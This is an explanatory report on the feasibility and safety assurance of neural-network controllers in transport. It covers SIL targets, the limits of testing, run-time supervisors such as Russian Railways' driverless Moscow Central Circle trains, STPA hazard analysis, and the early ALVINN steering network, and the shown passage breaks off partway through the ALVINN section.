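# Neural networks as controllers in safety-critical transport systems: feasibility and assurance

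## How a trained network works inside a control loop, and why it is hard to assure

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers collect examples of inputs with known correct answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the function's answers come close to the known ones. For more than three decades, engineers have tried using such networks to steer cars, help fly damaged aircraft, warn of mid-air collisions and spot obstacles ahead of driverless trains.

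All of these uses are safety-critical, which means that a failure can kill or injure people. They raise questions of feasibility (does the network do the job?) and assurance, which Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, describe as creating enough confidence that the network will not fail unforeseeably. A good demonstration drive is strong evidence of feasibility but contributes very little to assurance, which is the harder problem.

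### The control loop

When a train has to hold 60 km/h, a sensor measures its speed, and a controller compares the measurement with the target and computes a command. An actuator (the motor or the brake) carries out the command, the train speeds up or slows down, and the sensor measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's output changes the vehicle's state, and that state becomes the controller's next input. Gradients, wind and wet rails continually disturb the train, and the loop has to correct for them.

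The usual controller in such a loop is the proportional–integral–derivative or PID controller. If e is the gap between target and measurement, it computes

u = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (rate of change of e)

and sends u to the actuator. It has three constants, and as Schöning and Pfisterer (2023), in *Safe and Trustful AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, point out, its popularity rests on the fact that engineers understand how to adjust them. It copes badly with strongly nonlinear processes, and it has no way of turning a camera image into a steering angle. A neural network can do that, at a price in constants: the networks that Schöning and Pfisterer call lightweight have up to four million. Speed is no obstacle, since such a network typically computes its output in under 3.9 milliseconds.

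### The network as a function

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Write x for the input, a list of numbers such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel in an image. Write u for the output, such as a steering angle. Each inner layer multiplies the list that it receives by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero. With two inner layers:

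h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)

u = W₃h₂ + b₃

Units that cut off negative values in this way are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The three lines together make one function, u = f(x), which would reduce to a single linear formula without the cut-off. The cut-off gives f a graph made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and a network with enough units can follow very complicated relationships. Schöning and Pfisterer cite a theorem that multilayer feed-forward networks can approximate any measurable function as closely as one likes. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

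Training starts from N labelled examples, pairs of an input xᵢ and its correct answer uᵢ, and looks for the weights that make the average error small:

minimise (1/N) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − uᵢ)²

Back-propagation calculates how the error changes with each weight, and the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. These two steps repeat many thousands of times. The error sum includes only the N training examples. After training, engineers test the network on labelled examples that they kept out of training and, if the error is low enough, freeze the weights.

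### Three places for a network

A network can replace the controller outright, turning sensor readings into steering or braking commands. Any error it makes is then a wrong command. Alternatively, a PID controller can stay in place while a network resets its three constants as the vehicle runs. Schöning and Pfisterer advise against this second arrangement for time- and safety-critical processes, because the combined system can behave in far more ways than anyone could simulate or test.

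A network can also model how the vehicle responds to commands. Engineers train it on recordings of past commands and the motion that followed. A conventional controller, or the engineer designing one, then uses the model to work out which command will produce the required motion. The model's weakness is that the recordings seldom contain extreme cases. Schöning and Pfisterer therefore propose using physical equations to define behaviour at the extremes and recorded data for the ordinary range.

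The network can instead estimate the state of the surroundings, such as whether a person is on the track and how far away they are. A conventional rule then determines whether to brake.

A controller acts on a representation of the vehicle and its surroundings, which control engineers call a process model. A network that models the vehicle's response and a network that detects people on the track both supply part of it. The danger can lie in the process model rather than in the controller. If an obstacle detector reports a clear track when someone is standing on it, the train does not brake, even though the braking rule, the brake and the wiring all work as designed. Adler and colleagues therefore count a network as safety-critical if its output leads directly to harm or if the objects it detects are a direct input to control. They exclude networks that only advise a human who makes the final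 decision.

The word "supervised" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In machine learning, supervised learning is the procedure described above, training on examples with known correct answers. Unsupervised learning has no answers to work from, and in reinforcement learning the network learns from rewards for its own trials. A group of Russian railway engineers uses the word differently. In *Big Data-Based Methods for Functional Safety Case Preparation*, Rozenberg, Olshansky and Ozerov (2023) use "supervised artificial neural network" to mean one with a separate supervisor algorithm that checks every output before it reaches the actuator. They also write of "supervised machine learning algorithms" in that sense, which almost any reader from computer science will misread. The abstract of *Safety model construction for a complex automatic transportation system* uses the same phrase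 for a virtual model used in train control. How engineers trained a network does not determine whether anything checks its outputs in service. Below, "trained network" means one fitted to labelled answers and then frozen, and "network with a supervisor" means one whose outputs a separate algorithm checks.

### What "unpredictable" means

People often say that neural networks are unpredictable, and in the most literal sense this is false. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a systematic review of the research, note that a network trained only during development has fixed weights and acts deterministically. Feed it the same input twice and it returns the same output twice. (A network that goes on learning in operation is a different thing, and needs checks while it runs.)

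*Innovative Methods of Ensuring the Functional Safety of Train Control Systems* lists the "random nature" of parameters produced by training among the features of intelligent train control. This is a fair description of how the parameters arise. Training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. The randomness ends once an engineer has stored one of these networks.

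What remains is a problem about inputs that nobody has tried. A small constructed example makes it concrete. Suppose a lane-keeping network has one input, e, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre, and one output, u, the angle in degrees at which the car should point, with positive angles to the right. All the training examples come from careful driving within one metre of the centre, and in all of them the correct answer is u = −2e. Here are two functions that a ReLU network can represent exactly:

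f(e) = −2e

g(e) = −2e + 5 · max(0, e − 1)

The functions f and g both have zero error on every training example. They also agree on every held-out example from the same careful driving, so no test on that data can distinguish them. At three metres, f points the car 6 degrees to the left, back towards its lane, while g points it 4 degrees to the right, off the road. Nothing in the training procedure requires f rather than g.

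An engineer could plot the graph of a network with one input and see the crease, but can't do that when the input is a camera image. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so any set of examples covers a tiny fraction of them. Engineers also can't safely assume that an input close to a training example will get a similar answer. Many of the papers that Zhang and Li reviewed concern adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered by a small amount so that a network misclassifies them. Schöning and Pfisterer similarly note that systematically testing a controller over a chosen range of inputs can still miss anomalies between the tested points.

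In a closed loop, one wrong output can lead to a larger one. Suppose g is steering the car and a gust pushes it 1.5 metres to the right. g steers half a degree to the left, which is weak but in the correct direction, and the car returns. If the gust pushes the car 1.8 metres, g steers 0.4 degrees to the right. The car drifts further out, so the next input is larger, and so is the next wrong output. An error in a photo-sorting program doesn't change the next picture, but an error in a vehicle affects the next input and tends to move it further from the training data. Researchers who train cars to imitate human drivers call this compounding error.

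A trained network is "unpredictable", then, in a fairly exact sense. Its output is determined for every input, but for most inputs no requirement constrains that output. The control loop can also take the vehicle from situations whose inputs engineers have examined into situations whose inputs they have not.

### What a safety engineer has to show

Industry standards specify what counts as safe enough. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic control, and the automotive standard ISO 26262 derives from it. Rozenberg and colleagues give its definition of safety integrity as the probability that a system correctly performs its safety functions under all specified conditions within a specified period. Safety integrity levels (SILs) grade this from 1 to 4. Each level sets a limit on the rate of dangerous failures and the rigour required in development. For a function in continuous use,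 SIL 4 covers rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 covers rates from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵. In aviation, the customary ceiling for failures that would destroy an airliner is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A claim about a system's failure rate holds only within its operating domain, the specified conditions in which the system is designed and permitted to work, such as speed, weather, light and type of line or road. This domain is easy to write down for a PID speed controller, but for a neural network that processes camera images it ought to include everything that changes an image, and no one has a complete list.

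Zhang and Li report that ISO 26262 requires developers to produce a safety case, which it defines as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development shows they are met. Completeness is hard to show for a trained network because engineers use one when they cannot write down what something, such as a pedestrian, looks like. The training examples then stand in for part of the specification.

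The safety standards of the time offered little help. IEC 61508 did not recommend artificial intelligence techniques, and Zhang and Li concluded in 2019 that it could not be used to verify neural control software. For railways, Rozenberg and colleagues describe a proposed safety case for autonomous trains in which an "Intelligent Train Protection" zone lies outside what SIL 4 covers, because the system's behaviour there is uncertain or only partly observable. This leaves open what level of safety the zone does have.

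### Why testing alone falls short

A vehicle's operating record cannot replace a safety argument for the strictest targets, because the vehicle would have to run for an impractically long time to demonstrate such low failure rates.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). If n hours have passed without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

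e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand hours of operation without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 0.003 per hour. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one vehicle running day and night, or about 340 years for a fleet of a thousand.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for cars. Americans in 2013 suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles establish R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Matching that death rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million failure-free miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time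 had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

The figure of 275 million miles is optimistic because it applies only if nobody dies. If one death occurs, their formula for an imperfect record raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper bound on it, would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one are enough to bound the injury rate.

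A fleet of 5,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in three months at the same pace, so a large commercial service can collect this sort of evidence, but only after release, with the public on the road. Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show beforehand. The road benchmark is also less strict than aviation's. At 25 miles per hour it comes to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 270 times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, although a death and a dangerous failure are not quite the same event.

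The calculation also relies on assumptions that may not hold for a trained network. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a post by the dependability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on a mailing list for safety engineers, which describes the main one as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Retraining changes the system because it produces a new function, so strictly the count of accident-free distance restarts at zero. Operating in a new city or through a first winter changes the way the system is used. Strigini adds that the long wait applies to someone whose only evidence is the accident-free distance. Good evidence of other kinds can shorten it.

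### Four kinds of evidence

Engineers have proposed four kinds of assurance method. Testing runs the network or the whole vehicle on chosen cases, in simulation or outdoors. Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Run-time monitoring checks inputs, outputs or the vehicle's state during operation. In controlled development, engineers plan and record how they gather data and how they train and accept the network.

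Zhang and Li show that early research was spread unevenly across these kinds of evidence. They searched six digital libraries for work from January 2011 to November 2018, screened 950 papers, followed up references and ended with 83. They grouped 79 of these into five themes by each paper's aim rather than its kind of evidence, so the right-hand column below is an approximate match.

| Theme in Zhang and Li | Papers | Nearest kind of evidence |
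|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: explaining how a network reaches its output | 31 | None directly |
| Robustness to erroneous or manipulated inputs | 17 | Testing, controlled development, some monitoring |
| Safety properties of the controlled system | 13 | Formal verification for the most part; run-time monitoring in one paper |
| Resilience to hardware and software failures | 11 | Controlled development, some monitoring |
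| Completeness of tests | 7 | Testing |

The largest group of papers is the least useful for a safety case. Zhang and Li call interpretability a crucial need, but they judge that explanations of single decisions and pictures of a network's inner layers are "not meaningful for safety assurance", and they count 25 of the group's 31 papers as one of these two types. Only 13 of the 83 papers overall concern cars and five concern aircraft, while railways do not appear as a category.

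Software testers use code coverage to check that their tests have run every line of a program. A trained network has few lines to run, so much of the work on test completeness is about finding a substitute. One proposal, neuron coverage, measures the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, and tools then generate images to activate the rest. Zhang and Li object that these tools cannot guarantee that the images match real driving scenes. A test can also activate a faulty unit without revealing the fault. In the lane-keeping example above, a single test at e = 1.1 activates the faulty third unit, but the output of g still steers the right way.

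Formal verification would expose the fault in g, because a proof that the car always turns back towards its lane would fail for every e above 1.67. Network size limited verification in this period. An early tool handled networks of three layers and at most 64 inputs, whereas even the tiny grey picture has 10,000. A proof also requires a property that can be stated in terms of the inputs. "Never point away from the lane centre" is easy to write when the input is a distance. When the input is an image, the property requires a formal definition of "there is a person on the track", which engineers did not have when they turned to a network.

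Developers of ordinary software have long relied on controlled development. Standards such as ISO 26262 require known good practices, and following them gives confidence that the failure rate is low enough. Adler and colleagues argue that these practices do not carry over easily to neural networks, because restrictions on programming language and inspections of source code are of little use on a table of weights. They selected 43 of 885 documents and drew from them ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for making networks fit for critical use. They say the field lacks a link between using such a method and justified confidence that failures are rare. European aviation's "learning assurance" is an attempt to establish that link.

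Redundancy is the classic remedy for unreliable parts, but two networks protect against each other's errors only if they err on different occasions. Two networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same pedestrian. Zhang and Li found no study on defending against such common-cause failures.

The remaining approach, run-time monitoring, is the closest to traditional engineering, but it has only one paper under safety properties. Schöning and Pfisterer propose two designs. In one, a switch hands control to a conventional fallback controller when the network crosses preset thresholds, which they concede are not trivial to set. In the other, the conventional controller always computes the command, and the network may adjust it only within fixed bounds. An engineer then has to show that the system is safe under any adjustment within those bounds, regardless of how the network produced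 it. Adler and colleagues observe that a separate supervisory channel takes the network off the safety-critical path altogether, and that the challenge is then to keep the supervisor from degrading the system's performance.

Both designs suit a network that serves as the controller, because a conventional algorithm can check a steering angle against the vehicle's measured position and speed. They help much less when the network detects obstacles, because the monitor can overrule a report of a clear track only if it has another way to detect a person, such as a radar or laser scanner with conventional software. If that second channel is reliable enough on its own, the network can improve performance without adding a safety burden. Otherwise, the safety case has to rest partly on the network.

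## The Russian railway proposal: a neural network checked by a supervisor algorithm

NIIAS, the research institute of Russian Railways, is introducing driverless control on the Moscow Central Circle, a passenger line that rings the city on open track, and at Luzhskaya, a freight station near the Baltic coast. The key component is machine vision, in which convolutional neural networks (a type suited to images) search camera pictures for obstacles. Rozenberg and colleagues at NIIAS call the safety case the most complicated part of the job. They propose a neural network checked by a supervisor algorithm, an idea that Ozerov and Olshansky had explored two years earlier in *Safety model construction for a complex automatic transportation system*.

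### How the design works

The design has four steps:

1. The network receives a signal from outside and computes an output.
2. A checking algorithm tests whether the output lies in D, the set of acceptable processes. If so, the output goes to the actuator.
3. If not, a component known as the limiter produces a different output, with a confidence P that is always below 100%.
4. The checking algorithm tests the new output against D too. The search continues until an output passes or a time limit ends it.

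Rozenberg and colleagues describe the limiter as a history of past processes and reactions but don't specify its decision algorithm. They give more detail on latency, the delay between a signal and the resulting command. If the limiter's first attempt fails, the delay is at least two steps and can continue indefinitely until a time control unit stops the search. They say the check and the search should be fast enough to keep the total delay "reasonable", but give no figure.

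The value of P matters less for safety than it seems to, because the limiter's outputs have to pass the same check as the network's. But P affects delay considerably. Suppose that P is the chance of one attempt landing in D, that it equals 90%, and that attempts are independent, although the paper establishes none of this. The first three attempts would then all fail in one search out of 1,000. If the check rejects one network output an hour and the time limit allows three attempts, the train will have no accepted command about once in 1,000 hours. SIL 2, the second-lowest safety integrity level, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The design therefore needs a default command that requires no search, such as full braking, but the written description does not specify one.

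The authors also say that it would be incorrect to claim strict Lyapunov stability for such a system. Lyapunov stability is the usual test of a conventional controller. Let x*(t) be the planned motion and x(t) the actual one. The motion is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that

|x(0) − x*(0)| < δ implies |x(t) − x*(t)| < ε for all later t.

If the system is stable, a vehicle that starts close enough to the plan stays inside a tube of radius ε around it. Rozenberg and colleagues say that a stable system's behaviour near the tube can be predicted with 100% probability. They say little about why this claim can't be made for a system with a supervisor. The likely reason is that a stability proof requires a known law of motion for the closed loop. In this design, the law changes whenever the limiter takes over, the limiter's algorithm is unspecified, and its output may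 arrive late or not at all.

A train can lose Lyapunov stability and still be safe, as when it departs from its planned motion to stop short of a fallen tree. The design needs a guarantee that the train never leaves the set of safe states, and that guarantee depends on D. Rozenberg and colleagues want to estimate the boundaries of D with Big Data algorithms. If those algorithms learn from records of past operation, which contain few emergencies, D will have the same gap as a network's training examples. The authors also insist on using model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a formal model, in every case, but this helps only with situations that somebody has put into the model.

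The design also does not match the trains, whose vision network outputs reports such as "track clear" rather than commands. A checker can reject such a report only if it has a second way to observe the track.

Rozenberg and colleagues leave two tasks open: proving that the algorithms are controllable at least "at the output", and devising a practicable method of control and evaluating its stability. They write that work on specific software and hardware should begin only after both are done. Yet they also say that engineering implementations using the proposed methods are already undergoing trials, on laboratory benches and in the field. They report no results from those trials (no count of rejected outputs, measured delay, value of P or failure rate), so the paper is best read as a sketch of a design.

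### When a check can make an unverified controller safe

Control engineers call the general principle the Simplex architecture. A complicated, unverified controller may run the vehicle as long as a simple, verified controller could still bring it to safety. A decision rule switches control to the simple controller just before the vehicle reaches a state where that would no longer be possible. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complicated controller, which makes the architecture appealing to those working with neural networks.

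The principle works if the checker can compute D in time, every state it accepts has a safe continuation, the fallback works, and the checker receives the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

Take a train moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 0.7 m/s² after a reaction time of 2 seconds. To stop, it needs

20 × 2 + 20² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 40 + 286 ≈ 326 m.

A simple rule for D follows: the train may keep its speed only if the nearest obstacle is more than 326 m away.

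The supervisor's search time enters the braking formula through the first term. If the supervisor searches for 3 seconds without success and then brakes, the train covers another 60 m and needs 386 m to stop. D cannot be computed if the search has no time limit, so the NIIAS limit has to be a number in the formula.

The need for a safe continuation rules out a tempting shortcut, which is to accept any state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A train 300 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything, but no command can now prevent a collision. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the aircraft version: a plane at the minimum permitted distance from another, closing too fast to avoid it. They write the safe set as all states x for which

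hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i,

choosing the functions hᵢ so that from any state in the set some available command keeps the vehicle in it. For the train, h can be the spare distance, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance.

Hobbs and colleagues then use a filter, which changes the network's command as little as possible. If the network wants command u_des, the filter sends the command u that minimises

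|u_des − u|² subject to dhᵢ/dt + α(hᵢ) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The spare distance may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. With α(h) = 0.1h, for instance, the train can cruise at 20 m/s until it has 200 m to spare, after which the filter starts to slow it. A switching design would leave the network alone for longer and then substitute a complete safety manoeuvre. The filter gives a smoother ride, but both depend on the same safe set.

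The fallback is usually the most trusted part of the system, and on a railway it is the brake. But a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² depends on the wheels and rails as much as on the brake. If the rails are slippery and the train manages only 0.5 m/s², it needs 440 m to stop, and a check based on 326 m will approve states from which it can't stop in time.

Knowing the true state is even harder. Suppose an obstacle is 310 m away, but a sensor with a 10% error reads 341 m. The check passes because the reading exceeds the train's 326 m stopping distance. Even if the train brakes at once, it reaches the obstacle at roughly 17 km/h and overruns it by about 16 m. This happens even though every component performs as its designers expected and the checker's arithmetic is correct.

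An engineer who knows that the sensor can overstate distances by up to 10% can compensate by requiring a reading of at least 358 m. A margin cannot help when the vision network misses an obstacle altogether, because the checker then has no distance to correct and D contains every speed up to the line limit.

### Looking for hazards when nothing has broken

Two established hazard analysis methods would have trouble with that example. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from each component, lists the ways it can fail and works out the consequences. In *Safety model construction for a complex automatic transportation system*, Ozerov and Olshansky call these methods "local" and argue that machine learning in the control loop makes them harder to apply. The train then contains subsystems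 that nothing fully supervises and nobody can fully predict. A network that misses a person in a grey coat has not broken, because it is computing exactly the function it learned in training.

Ozerov and Olshansky instead use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), with the Moscow Central Circle as their example. They combine it with control theory and ISO/PAS 21448, a specification for hazards that arise from the limits of a function rather than from faults. They also want a library of scenarios to reduce the range of unsafe situations that nobody has anticipated. Analysts use STPA to look for control actions that are unsafe in their context. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can reveal.

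The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. For a train on the circle, one loss to prevent is the death of a person on the track, and the matching hazard is a train moving with too little distance to stop. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the train must always be able to stop short of anything on the track.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. On the fully driverless train now under test, an onboard controller commands the motors, brakes and doors, and receives speed, position and the vision network's reports. A remote operator is above the controller in this structure and, according to Kommersant's *В Москве на МЦК начали тестировать полностью беспилотный поезд «Ласточка»*, can brake the train and work its doors.

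The third step is to identify how each command could be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues list four ways: a controller gives the command in the wrong context, fails to give it when needed, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The table applies these to two commands in a constructed example.

| How the command is unsafe | Onboard controller brakes | Remote operator cancels an alarm |
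|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | The train brakes hard for a shadow and standing passengers fall | The object is a person, and the operator takes it for a bag |
| Missing | A person is on the track and the train keeps its speed | A bag holds the train in a place where passengers may climb out |
| Bad timing | Braking starts inside the stopping distance | The operator releases the train before the person has left the track |
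| Wrong duration | Braking ends when the person drops out of the camera's view | The cancellation stays in force and suppresses the next alarm |

The last step is to find scenarios that would lead to each entry. The brake command may be missing because a cable failed, which a fault tree would find, but also because the network missed the person or fog cut its detection range below the stopping distance. The operator's mistake may result from ten false alarms that morning, a frozen video image, or an alarm from another train at the same moment. Each scenario yields a requirement, such as a lower speed in fog or a cancellation that expires after a few seconds.

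Researchers have found hazards of this sort on other railways. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), an STPA of planned semi-automatic operation on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, includes the case of a train departing while a passenger stands undetected between the train and the platform doors. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2026) compares high-speed operation with and without a conductor who can intervene in emergencies. The conductor adds redundancy but also creates new risks, because the conductor and the control room may be unclear about who is responsible, or each may assume that the other knows something. These risks are directly relevant to Moscow, where a human is the backup for the network.

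STPA does not assign probabilities, so it cannot by itself support a claim to a safety integrity level. It produces requirements for the train, but someone still has to show that the vision network meets them.

The analysis by Hobbs and colleagues shows how much protection engineers would want around a neural controller even in a test. It examines "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight in which a network trained by reinforcement learning steers a wingman aircraft into formation behind a piloted leader. Hobbs and colleagues did the analysis before anyone built the system, to find its requirements. They name five kinds of accident and six hazards, such as losing control or coming too close to another aircraft.

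The network has three layers of protection. The filter keeps the wingman clear of the leader and inside the permitted airspace, a separate monitor switches off the whole experiment if quantities such as airspeed or load leave a narrow range, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any moment. The network also operates only in daylight and good visibility, with no other traffic nearby except a camera plane, and the leader flies a manoeuvre planned in advance. By contrast, the NIIAS description has a single check, consisting of a limiter and a timer, for a passenger railway that runs in all seasons.

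The larger difference is the information available to the checker. A person on a railway line transmits no position, but the leading aircraft does, so the wingman's filter can calculate the separation without a camera. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues list loss of GPS, communication and sensing among the scenarios that could lead to a collision.

### The shunting locomotive

Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024), in *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, quantitatively analyse a related design for a shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a station at low speed. Two of the three work at NIIAS and the third at TÜV Rheinland, a certification company. The locomotive's control system reads the shunting signals and prevents it from passing any that show stop. Machine vision is used to look for obstacles, and a separate safety device monitors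 the control system.

The control system has only one channel, so according to the paper it can't rise above SIL 2. The proposal adds a "virtual" second channel. The safety device's software generates an ordered sequence of instructions, which the control system carries out as a series of reference signatures. A fault shows up as a departure from the expected series. The vision equipment is checked separately against the control system's data and cameras beside the track.

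To estimate the effect, the authors use a Markov model, which lists the possible states of a system and the rate at which it jumps from one to another. There are eight states here, from everything working to all three parts having failed. The locomotive leaves the fully working state as soon as any part fails, so the mean time it spends there, which the authors count as SIL 3, is

T = 1 / (λ_SD + λ_M + λ_MV),

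where the λs are the failure rates of the safety device, the control system and the machine vision. The authors set λ_SD at 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the other two parts each failed once in 100,000 hours, T would be about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years.

The researchers conclude that the second channel raises the locomotive from SIL 2 to SIL 3 and holds it there for over a quarter of the mean time to system failure. The mean time until the locomotive has to stop for safety reasons can triple. Cutting the repair time after a dangerous failure from a week to an hour also lowers the model's hazard coefficient almost thirtyfold.

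These results are calculated, and they depend on the assumption that the monitoring detects practically every failure. In the model, the system goes directly from "everything works" to the dangerous state when the control system fails and the monitoring misses it. If the control system failed once in 100,000 hours and the monitoring caught 99% of failures, the remaining 1% would amount to one undetected failure in 10 million hours, which is the entire SIL 3 allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming near-perfect detection makes this path almost negligible. The authors justify the assumption by citing the signatures and the comparisons, but they give no measurements of how many failures either one catches.

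In the model, an undetected machine-vision failure leads to a safe state in which the driver takes control, but it is unclear what would prompt the driver to do so if nobody has detected the failure. The failure rate λ_MV also covers only equipment failures, so it excludes cases in which a working camera and network overlook a shunter between two wagons.

The same paper contains a second model, for automatic train operation in general. In it, the probability of a dangerous failure within t hours tends towards (λ/2)·t, where λ is the failure rate of the vision equipment. This result holds in the limit of no disturbing weather, so it excludes the snow, fog and rain that the paper lists as threats to obstacle detection. The paper acknowledges that the system is new, that no operating statistics exist and that the aim is to find the most important factors rather than to predict a rate. It also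 states that such systems will not do better than SIL 2, and that nobody can fully trust them to protect a train without an operator's involvement. Yet its conclusion requires the machine vision to meet SIL 4, which would make most of the rest of the system unnecessary if anyone could demonstrate it.

The proposal's practical suggestions are better than its figures. One is to tune the onboard system towards false alarms and let a remote driver cancel them by radio, because without that override a plastic bag could halt the train. This shifts errors in the safe direction, but it makes the protection depend partly on a human's judgement and a good video link.

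The other suggestion addresses the problem of knowing the true state. Signals, equipment cabinets and the masts that carry the overhead wire stand at exactly known positions along the line, so a train with a map can continually test its vision by checking whether the network has found the next mast at the right distance. The network can remain a black box, because the test only compares its output with known correct answers. The test would reveal a dirty lens or thick fog at once, and the result could be used in the braking rule. If the farthest mast that the network recognises is 200 m away, the train with 0.7 m/s² of braking should go no faster than about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h. The test can't establish that a network good at finding masts is equally good at finding people.

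### The trials in Moscow

The Central Circle uses electric trains called Lastochka ("swallow"). Rollingstock World's *Russian Railways to introduce 60 driverless EMUs on Moscow Central Circle* describes two that NIIAS has equipped. One has carried passengers since 2024 in an automated test mode, and the other is a testbed without regular passengers.

Railways grade automation from GoA1 to GoA4. The passenger train is at GoA3, but Vedomosti's *На МЦК начали тестировать «Ласточку» с полностью беспилотным управлением* (2026) reports that a driver still sits in the cab, supervises the run and is responsible for the doors. Tests of GoA4, with nobody in the cab, began on the Moscow Central Circle in August 2026. Eventually, one remote operator is meant to oversee four trains.

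At the end of that month, Russian Railways said that the passenger train had completed over 3,500 laps and 200,000 km, according to m24.ru's *РЖД запустят еще 10 беспилотных "Ласточек" на МЦК в 2026 году* (2026). A year earlier, the transport minister had said that it had covered several tens of thousands of kilometres without incidents, according to www1.ru's *A Year Without Worries* (2025). Even if all 200,000 km were free of dangerous failures, they would represent 5,000 hours at an average of 40 km/h. This would support a claim of at most 6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour with 95% confidence, which is 600 times the SIL 2 ceiling, and a driver was there to step in. The number of times the driver did so would be more informative, but the announcement doesn't include it. The mayor of Moscow reported no driver interventions in over 4,000 km for a separate metro train on test without passengers.

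NIIAS has also compared the system with human drivers. Several drivers and the system had to identify signs and obstacles shown in random order, and a deputy director of the institute's St Petersburg branch told reporters that the system was faster. Faster identification is useful because a train moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m every second. A safety case must also show how often the system missed an obstacle that the drivers saw, and Vedomosti's report does not give that figure.

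The timetable for fully driverless trains has slipped. Before the 2024 launch, TASS reported a plan to introduce a completely autonomous train in 2026, and Rollingstock World's *RZD specified terms for launching automated trains on MCC* gave the same year for its certification. www1.ru's *60 Fully Autonomous Lastochka Trains Planned for Launch* (2026) describes a plan to equip 139 trains at the third grade between 2026 and 2029, with drivers in their cabs, and to introduce 60 fully driverless trains after 2029.

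Outside the institute, ITMO University in St Petersburg has worked since 2021 on proving the train's functional safety, according to ITMO.NEWS's *ITMO Researchers Involved in Developing Driverless Train*. ibtrans.ru's *Expertise of the software security integrity level* describes a separate assessment of the obstacle detection unit's software. Its tasks include finding the highest speed at which the train can recognise an object and still stop before reaching it, but the description does not give that speed. *Методы обеспечения функциональной безопасности инновационных систем на примере СККСП*, a NIIAS presentation by Попов, Родиманова and Раков, says that machine vision is hard to interpret, that no formalised approach to verifying it exists, and that the Russian versions of the functional safety standards do not cover it.

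## Teaching a car to steer by imitating human drivers

In two American research vehicles, built about 25 years apart, a trained neural network controlled the steering directly, turning camera images into steering commands. Neither design included a separate algorithm to check those commands. Both networks eventually learned by imitation. Engineers recorded what a human driver saw and did, and used the driver's steering as the correct answer.

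### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) in 1989 to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which had 1,217 inputs. A video image of 30 by 32 points supplied 960 of them, a laser range finder supplied 256, and the last indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. An inner layer of 29 units led to 46 outputs, 45 of which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van took the direction whose unit had the highest value.

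Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on human driving, because collecting enough real pictures in varied conditions was difficult. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. A conventional program from the same university drove the course about as accurately at twice the speed, but such programs had taken many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour. At forks, the network could output two very different directions at once, which made the steering swing between them.

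Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver. The network was tiny, with 960 inputs, five inner units, 30 outputs and about 5,000 weights. Someone drove the van at 4 mph for about five minutes, covering roughly a third of a mile, while the network trained on the live camera images.

Pomerleau anticipated two problems. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the examples never show how to return there after drifting away. A long straight stretch fills the training set with almost identical pictures, which makes the network lose what it had learned about bends.

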